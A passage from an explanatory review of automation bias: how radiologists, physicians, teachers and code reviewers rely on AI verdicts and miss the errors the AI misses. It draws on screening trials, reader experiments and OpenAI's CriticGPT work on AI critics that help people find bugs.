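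The software missed 20 of the cancers, which gave the 18 readers a total of 360 chances to find one it had missed. Working alone, they succeeded 37 times, or about 10%, compared with about 69% for the cancers the software detected. They hadn't yet seen the software's output, so it could not have influenced them directly. After they saw it, they abandoned only one of their 37 correct findings.

Shared difficulty therefore explains nearly all the shared misses in this study. Readers had missed 90% of what the software missed before they saw its output, so relying on it could add very few shared misses. The result also suggests that people seldom give up a cancer they have already recorded. It is weaker evidence about how the software affects search, because every reader knew the software's output would follow, and no group worked without that expectation.

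Mammography readers who had the AI's output from the start behaved differently. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists examined mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each case separately and discussed it if either found it suspicious. They did this first without AI, then at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system that scored each case and marked suspicious areas.

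With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Compared with reading without it, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed. Across both reading positions, assessments changed from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive six times. Of the 168 changes to negative, 57 were for cancers.

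Almost all of these changes (161 of 168) concerned cases that readers had placed in the least suspicious positive category. Readers hardly ever dropped a case that had looked clearly malignant, which fits a change in judgment. But reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds per case, so they may have searched less as well. The manufacturer's system used a threshold suited to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues concluded that it had shifted readers towards the system's balance of sensitivity and specificity.

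The radiologists detected 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. The AI alone detected 261, so it must have missed at least 46 of the cancers they found without it and at least 23 of those they found with it. The study does not give the exact numbers. All the readings with AI came second, so practice or growing familiarity with the set could account for part of the change.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was sometimes an AI system and sometimes another radiologist. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings (62%) when the first reader had missed it, and in 13 of 316 (4%) when the first reader had found it.

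The gap of about 57 points does not measure the effect of reliance, because everyone in the study read the cases with a first opinion. It also combines misses by the AI with misses by radiologists.

Sossavi and colleagues did find evidence that readers don't simply defer to machines. Second readers corrected the AI's mistakes more readily than those of human colleagues, and they corrected more mistakes overall when they knew who or what had made the first reading (19.1%, compared with 13.6%). They also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of which the AI had marked. But they showed their scepticism mostly by removing the AI's false marks, and a reader who distrusts what the AI has marked may still not search the areas it left unmarked.

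### Screening programmes

These reader studies use small image sets in which cancer is much more common than in real screening, and the readers' decisions don't affect patients. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomized studies, while randomized trials of detection tasks have shown improvements.

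*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. After statistical adjustment, readers detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. Readers with AI support also recalled slightly fewer women.

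The AI in PRAIM helped radiologists in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in their list of cases. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert and the place to look only if the radiologist had already judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI considered it highly suspicious.

The "normal" tags are the closest evidence of what happens when a modern assistant finds nothing. The AI computed a tag for every woman, but only radiologists who chose the AI viewer could see it. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal (0.13 per 1,000). In the control group, where the tag was hidden, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000).

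We would expect this if the tag made radiologists less careful, but it could also result from how they chose when to use the AI viewer. They decided case by case, and used it more often for examinations with the "normal" tag. They may have used it most for those that also looked normal to them, leaving fewer cancers to find. The rates also come from just 45 cancers and are not adjusted for these choices.

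Radiologists' handling of the tagged examinations before diagnosis slightly favours the second explanation. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a joint discussion with colleagues, and the AI group recalled slightly more of the women (1.2%, compared with 1.1%). Radiologists who had stopped looking would probably have raised fewer concerns. The AI group spent less time on tagged examinations than on those in the middle range (a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30), but normal mammograms may take less time to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group.

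Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the harm would be small compared with the benefit. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged examinations, 16 more than they did. They found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, although a second radiologist might have caught some of those anyway. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other checked the images without seeing the tag.

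PRAIM can't supply a conditional miss rate because it counts only the cancers that screening found. To know how many tagged cancers everybody missed, researchers would have to follow the women and record *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening result and the next appointment.

The Swedish trial MASAI followed about 106,000 women randomly assigned either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. A low rating therefore removed a human check and may also have affected the remaining radiologist's attention.

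Detection still rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez reports the final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, mainly because screening found more cancers. Interval cancers fell by much less than detection rose, so some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms before the next appointment.

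These totals do not show how often the single radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had rated low. A better total can hide misses on cases the computer did not flag, as happened with Skitka's monitoring aid. Measuring those misses would require counts of interval cancers broken down by AI score.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of how such a breakdown might look. It evaluated two versions of a commercial model, which gave the highest risk score to 87% and 94% of cancers detected at screening, but to only about 45% of interval cancers. In a programme that reserves double reading for the highest score, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

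Many interval cancers would have escaped two readers as well. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 19 cases (41%) were truly negative and that the original readers should clearly have caught the cancer in only eight. An AI system marked the correct location in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong location in 11.

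## Wrong all-clear verdicts and the explanations that come with them

When the mammography software missed a cancer, it usually left the place unmarked, and the reader had to decide what the missing mark meant. A language model often also gives a reason for its verdict. If asked to check the charity's receipt function, it might reply that the code is correct because the condition covers 1 January to 31 December of the chosen year. The verdict is false, and the reason concerns the line that contains the bug. A reviewer who was about to test a gift made on 31 December now has a reason to check something else instead.

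A wrong all-clear is a commission error in the terms used in aviation research, but like an omission error, it leaves a bug that nobody acts on. It counts toward the conditional miss rate whichever category it is put in. Researchers have mostly studied silence and assurance in separate experiments, so there is little direct evidence on which does more harm.

### Verdicts without reasons

The simplest form of assurance is a bare assertion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" (Scopes are the standard categories of emissions.) The researchers wrote the statements, modelling the errors on ones language models had made in earlier work.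 Participants were checking the figure attributed to the AI, with no separate assistant reviewing it.

Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts, although those rules appeared on every screen.

Participants' limited understanding of the subject, rather than deference to the AI, may explain the 69% miss rate. In another table, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. People who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted the figure, so participants seem to have relied on their own inadequate understanding in both cases. Nobody did the task without the AI's figures, so the experiment can't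 show how much of the 69% was due to reliance on the AI.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor three wrong figures at the start made people noticeably more careful. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but they let more errors through. A code reviewer may likewise object less often if approving takes one click and objecting means explaining what is wrong.

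Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat an error differently when they think an AI made it, in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. They told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an algorithm had, and changed nothing else between the two groups. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version only one was, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

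A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off in either version. In the harsh version, teachers were 1.38 points off on average when the mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labeled as the AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error with the human label. In the lenient version, teachers were 1.93 points off with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

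An all-clear is more like the lenient mark, because both overlook faults. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people accept an all-clear more readily because it comes from an AI, although the estimate for lenient marks is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). Most of the remaining error also had little to do with AI, since teachers were well over a point off even when they thought a colleague had given the suggested mark. Some of this error may reflect the teachers' own marking habits, which the experiment can't rule out because every group saw a suggested mark.

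Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI as competence. That is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI below the colleague in ability in both versions. The teachers gave those ratings only after marking. She also told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. Beck and colleagues' sceptics were more vigilant, but that study compared people with different attitudes, while the teachers' experiment compared two labels. A group that distrusts AI on average can still defer to it on a particular mark.

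Two medical studies show how widely responses to a verdict given without an explanation can vary. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The least experienced rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. By contrast, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases.

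### Verdicts with reasons

An early experiment tested ChatGPT verdicts that came with explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool a fact-checker. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people in each. The model, GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

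| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Claim, passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanations, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They did about as well with the passages (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

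Unlike the experiments with emissions figures and school marks, this one included people who judged the same items without AI. Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation were wrong 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only the claim, a reliance effect of 14 percentage points. But people who saw only the claim were mostly guessing, and few real reviewers have so little to go on. The effect was 19 points when the comparison was with people who had the passages. The difficulty of the claims also contributed to the shared errors, since people who never saw ChatGPT's answers also did worse on the claims it got wrong.

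These figures combine wrong all-clears, where the explanation supported a false claim, with cases where it opposed a true one. Each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations, so the percentages are rough. Si and colleagues also tried showing an argument for each side, which raised accuracy to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong but lowered it to 73% where it had been right.

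Later work with a newer model and trained professionals supports the same conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases. One group was offered unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other was offered ChatGPT-4o recommendations too, but the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

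The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference arose on the three flawed cases and came to about 28 points on each. Both groups had AI advice, so this difference is not a reliance effect. The group with planted errors received three bad recommendations in place of three good ones, and the trial can't separate the effect of receiving bad advice from the effect of losing good advice.

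The physicians probably could have done better with the same flawed advice. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when given cues about the advice's likely accuracy.

People outside medicine also have trouble telling a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The conversations changed beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. They had not been asked to check anything, so the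 result is better evidence of how persuasive false arguments can be than of how often a reviewer would catch them.

### How an explanation can hide an error

A reviewer working alone has to decide which parts of a program or claim need checking. When an AI assistant explains its verdict, it makes that choice for her by setting out the steps, the evidence for each and the conclusion. She may check every step, find it true, and never think of a step that the explanation leaves out.

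In defending the receipt function, the assistant mentions 1 January and 31 December, and both dates are in the code. The reviewer becomes more confident when she checks them, but the bug is in the comparison sign, which the assistant doesn't mention. If the assistant had said nothing, she would have had to work out for herself what the condition should do, and she might have noticed that it left out the last day.

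The fact-checking experiment offers some support for this account. People given the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people given only the passages. They spent slightly longer per claim (2.7 minutes, compared with 2.5), so they hadn't stopped reading. The explanation may have changed what they took from the passages, although with groups this small the difference in accuracy could be chance. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct, so the harm in those cases can't have come from following a wrong verdict.

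A wrong label can also affect how people interpret later evidence. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly labeled fictitious patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. Physicians gave the treatment and saw the results, which showed no difference between the groups, but they continued to judge the treatment by the AI's labels. They were no better at noticing the error than lay people in an earlier study.

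Explanations sometimes reveal the error. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation agreed with the claim. Contradictions like this accounted for about 41% of the cases in which participants who saw only an explanation overruled a wrong one.

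A better model would presumably contradict itself less often and give fewer wrong verdicts, but reviewers would find the remaining ones harder to spot. The conditional miss rate could then rise while the total number of missed errors fell, as in the earlier example of an improved assistant. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language by itself makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

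### Experts who overrule the AI too readily

Other experiments find the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as statistically independent of their own information, which is the same kind of mistake as multiplying two miss rates. If both the radiologist and the AI tend to miss faint cancers, two clear readings are weaker evidence of health than they seem. A radiologist who makes both mistakes could dismiss the AI when it disagrees with her and still be too reassured when it agrees.

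Physicians have left good advice from language models unused as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who had a language model in addition to their usual resources with physicians who did not have the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

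These findings are compatible with the harm from wrong verdicts because the studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues and Goh and colleagues averaged over all cases. If the AI is usually right, ignoring its good advice has a large effect on that average. Experiments with planted errors test cases where the AI is wrong and reviewers should ignore it. The same reviewers can make both kinds of mistake. Si and colleagues' participants accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong explanations and rejected 13% of its correct ones, often because of a guess or something they thought they knew. One rejected a correct explanation about Alcatraz because of a memory from a tour.

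What reviewers know before they see the verdict probably matters too. Radiologists can form their own view from the image, and in the chest X-ray study by Ueda and colleagues, readers who had already recorded a cancer almost never withdrew that finding. Many of Si and colleagues' participants said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. But having the evidence is not enough, since the Greek teachers could work out the fair mark from the checklist and still left much of the error uncorrected. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

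In ordinary practice, wrong advice may also have less influence than it does in an experiment full of planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which specialists saw patients with or without a chatbot's assessment. The researchers could not tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and concluded that the physicians had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. But the comparison covered all consultations, not just those in which the chatbot was wrong. When a physician would have made the same mistake as the chatbot on her own, the two groups' notes would look alike even if the chatbot's assurance had kept her from looking further.

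## Why reliance grows when the assistant is usually right

A reviewer at work doesn't know which of the assistant's verdicts are wrong, so she has to go by how often it has been right. This can look careless in experiments with planted errors.

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 programs to check and 10% of them contain an error. The assistant flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 260 flagged programs, of which 80 (31%) are faulty, and 740 unflagged programs, of which 20 (2.7%) are faulty. If she doesn't have time to read everything closely, she should start with the flagged programs.

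### When it makes sense to skip

Whether she should read the unflagged programs at all depends on what a missed error costs. A close reading is worthwhile if

P(program is faulty) × P(she finds the error) × cost of a missed error > cost of the reading

The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of all errors but only 41% of those the assistant misses, because they are harder. Working alone, she finds an error in 6% of her readings, so reading a program is worthwhile if catching an error is worth the effort of more than about 17 readings. With the assistant, she finds an error in only 1.1% of the unflagged programs she reads, so catching one has to be worth about 90 readings. If catching a typical error is worth 50, she is right to read every program when she works alone and to skip the unflagged ones when she has the assistant.

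A better assistant gives reviewers more reason to skip the programs it doesn't flag. If it flagged 95% of the faulty programs, only 0.7% of the unflagged ones would be faulty.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user is at fault and leads designers to respond with training and warnings. But a warning doesn't change the odds that the assistant is right. Alberdi and colleagues call the reviewer's behaviour "normative reliance", meaning reliance that a rational decision-maker would also show.

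Reliance can mean searching less, or requiring stronger evidence before acting on anything the tool has left unmarked. A breast screening programme, for example, can recall only so many women for further examination. If the tool's marks lead a mammogram reader to recall women she would otherwise have passed, she has to pass some borderline cases she would otherwise have recalled, and it makes sense to choose unmarked ones. She may then miss a cancer she would have caught without the tool, even if she misses fewer overall.

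Some reliance is less sensible. Alberdi and colleagues note that people may hand responsibility to a tool even when they don't trust it, much as people put in less effort when they work in a group.

### How sensible skipping does harm

The reviewer's rule works for the usual error. But suppose that one error in 100 exposes the donors' bank details, and that preventing it is worth 10,000 readings. Preventing the average missed error is then worth about 150 readings, so she should read every unflagged program. She is unlikely to learn this from experience. The assistant misses 20 errors per 1,000 programs, so it would miss one that exposes bank details about once in 5,000 programs. Skipping also saves her time, while the donors bear the loss. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool can reduce the number of misses and still increase the total damage if the misses it adds are the serious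 ones.

Averages also mislead when an assistant's misses are concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose 100 of the 740 unflagged programs handle dates, and these contain all 20 errors. The overall error rate is still 2.7%, but it is 20% for the date programs and zero for the rest. A reviewer who read only the date programs would find about eight errors, as many as by reading all 740, but a reviewer who knows only the average will skip them.

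The odds that the assistant is right can also change without the reviewer's knowledge. The mammogram readers in the 2004 London experiment had learned how to interpret a missing mark from a version of the test in which the tool performed much better.

### Reliability that never varies

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran an early experiment on *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a reliable system poorly. They reported in 1993 that operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

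This fits the idea that people learn how far they can rely on an aid and then stop checking. They are less likely to settle into a routine when the aid's reliability keeps changing. Developers should expect reviewers to be least prepared for a failure after a long period of steady performance, though this doesn't justify making a coding assistant erratic.

### Errors that seldom occur

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even without an assistant. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

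An assistant makes errors rarer in the work it leaves unflagged. In the example, 2.7% of the reviewer's unflagged programs are faulty instead of 10%, so the *low-prevalence effect* could make her worse at finding the remaining errors even when she does look.

Part of the effect comes from hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people could avoid many of these misses if they could correct their responses. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, let lay people do this. When 2% of the images contained a cancer, corrections reduced the miss rate from 18.5% to 10.2%, still far above the 0.7% miss rate when half the images contained one.

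In a second experiment, 24 other people did the task with simulated detection software that drew a red box on some images. It boxed 60% of the cancers correctly, drew the box in the wrong place for 20%, and drew nothing for the other 20%.

| What the software did | Cancers missed when 50% of images had one | Cancers missed when 2% of images had one |
|---|---|---|
| No software (first experiment) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
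| Boxed the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Boxed the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Drew no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Comparing the last row with the first gives a reliance effect of about one percentage point when cancers were common and 16 when they were rare. The comparison is rough because different people took part and those with the software saw five times as many images in the rare condition.

The participants' behaviour followed the odds fairly closely. In the rare condition, 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without. People took slightly longer to dismiss a healthy image if it had a box (0.75 seconds, compared with 0.67). They also missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box, perhaps because any box gave them a reason to look.

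The result did not carry over to a harder version of the task, in which participants looked for several kinds of mass. When masses were rare, participants with software missed 16% of the cancers it left unboxed, while a separate group without software missed 20%. But the group with software also reported a mass in 32% of the healthy images that had no box, compared with 13% of healthy images for the other group. People who report masses that readily will miss fewer cancers, whatever they think of the software.

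In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tested the interaction more directly by having the same people work with and without the software at both levels of rarity. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a perfectly formed letter T in images that resembled mammograms. They were more likely to miss a T when the software had missed it, and this effect was larger when 10% of the images contained a T than when 50% did. Drew and colleagues suggested that students who expected the software to mark a T wanted stronger evidence before reporting anything unmarked. In a second experiment, the software assessed only places the students had already selected, and its misses no longer affected them.

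A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. But if rarity explains even part of the gap, a reviewer who finds bugs every day could still be bad at finding a kind she meets once a year.

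Evidence is mixed on whether professionals miss more abnormalities when they are rare. Kunar and colleagues describe a study that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a clinic's ordinary work over six months. Readers missed more of them there than in a set with many cancers. Another study varied how often chest abnormalities appeared and found little effect on performance.

### Workload and expertise

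The operators that Parasuraman and colleagues studied detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of the automation's reliability. Kunar and colleagues also gave their participants only one task, but asked them to search each image and answer quickly.

False flags leave less time for checking unflagged programs. Suppose the code reviewer has 50 hours for her 1,000 programs, or three minutes each. If she spends ten minutes on each of the 260 flags, she has about half a minute left for each unflagged program. If the assistant flagged only 5% of the sound programs instead of 20%, she would have two minutes. With the higher rate of false flags, she searches the unflagged programs less because she lacks time, and she would do so even if she doubted that they were sound.

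The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that clinics often introduce AI to reduce the burden on clinicians, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. An employer creates the same problem by raising a programmer's quota because she now has an assistant.

Expertise can either reduce or increase reliance on the assistant. An expert who would find 80% of the errors left in unflagged programs gains twice as much from each reading as someone who would find 40%, so she has more reason to read them. But her time usually costs more, and long experience with a tool teaches her how seldom the programs it doesn't flag contain errors. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and co-workers, experience reduced but did not eliminate the harm from wrong suggestions. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on whether a person trusts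 the tool more than herself on the particular task. For example, a senior programmer may check an assistant's interpretation of business rules but trust its review of unfamiliar cryptography.

### Losing the skill to work alone

In the cases so far, the reviewer could have found the error if she had searched for it. But if she leaves the searching to the assistant for long enough, she may become worse at it.

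The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark polyps on the screen. The date then determined whether an examination used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Their main measure was the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

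That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they inspect the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

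The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Either the habit of waiting for marks also hurt their performance when the AI was on, or something unrelated to skill lowered detection in both groups.

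Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years, so a change in habits seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. Someone used to watching for the AI's marks might keep searching that way when the AI is turned off. If so, retraining might be quick, but Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether their performance recovered.

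In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors might be shifting their skill to other tasks. If the AI reliably finds polyps, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. This applies the rational argument for reliance to practice instead of a single decision. It has the same weakness, since doctors still need to find polyps themselves when the AI is absent or wrong, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to preserve that skill. The study also did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

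Budzyń and Romańczyk had told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", according to an article on The Hospitalist's website. They were more cautious in their reply to the letters, calling the work hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

If it is real, it makes reliance harder to measure. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the unaided group of a randomized AI trial may already be used to working with AI, which would make the AI look better than it is. Measurements of the reliance effect have the same problem. In the code review example, the effect was 26 points (85% minus 59%). If the unaided reviewers had spent a year with the assistant and now missed 70%, the measured effect would shrink to 15 points, even though the assisted reviewers still missed 85%.

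## Reviewing code and text with an AI critic

An AI critic built on a language model writes out its objections, and the reviewer can adopt the wording as her own. OpenAI researchers studied this kind of help before the company released ChatGPT, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained a language model to point out flaws in short summaries, then asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt one with a click and edit it.

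For every 100 flaws that people working alone listed, people with the critiques listed about 150, of which they took about 100 from the model and wrote about 50 themselves. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

The drop from 100 to 50 doesn't prove that the reviewers searched less, because a reviewer who noticed a flaw herself had no reason to write it up if the model already had.

A test with seeded errors came closer to settling this. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The critiques helped, but people still missed more than half of these flaws. The 45% includes both summaries where a critique named the flaw and summaries where none did, so it doesn't show how often people found flaws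 that the model missed. The researchers published the intended flaws and the critiques people saw, so others could still work this out.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT. CriticGPT reviewed programs written by ChatGPT, quoting suspect lines and commenting on each quotation.

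For most of the training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated four critiques of the altered program, three written by machine and one made from their own bug descriptions. Because they knew the bugs, they could check whether a critique mentioned them. Raters of unaltered code often disagreed about which critique was better.

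The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. After training, when CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure made it quote and comment on more passages, then selected the critique with the best combination of predicted rating and length. The researchers could adjust the weight given to length. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims.

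One task asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass this check. CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which the researchers considered exaggerated. A reviewer reading this critique has to recognize that the first comment matters much more than the second.

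Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT, when used without the search procedure, to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. A reviewer who is reassured when the critic reports no problems is most likely to miss these errors.

### What the contractors contributed

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors the critic's comments as a draft review to see how people worked with it. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own.

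Contractors who started from the critic's draft wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors who worked alone, meaning that raters thought their reviews left out fewer clear and severe problems. These reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Reviews by unassisted contractors contained even fewer. At a given level of comprehensiveness, contractor and critic together made fewer false claims than the critic alone.

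The contractors therefore mainly filtered the critic's comments. Filtering can't prevent a shared miss, because the draft contains no comment about a bug that the critic missed. The contractors mainly filtered even though the researchers made the comparison on programs in which an earlier contractor had already spotted a clear problem, and people caught such bugs more easily than planted ones.

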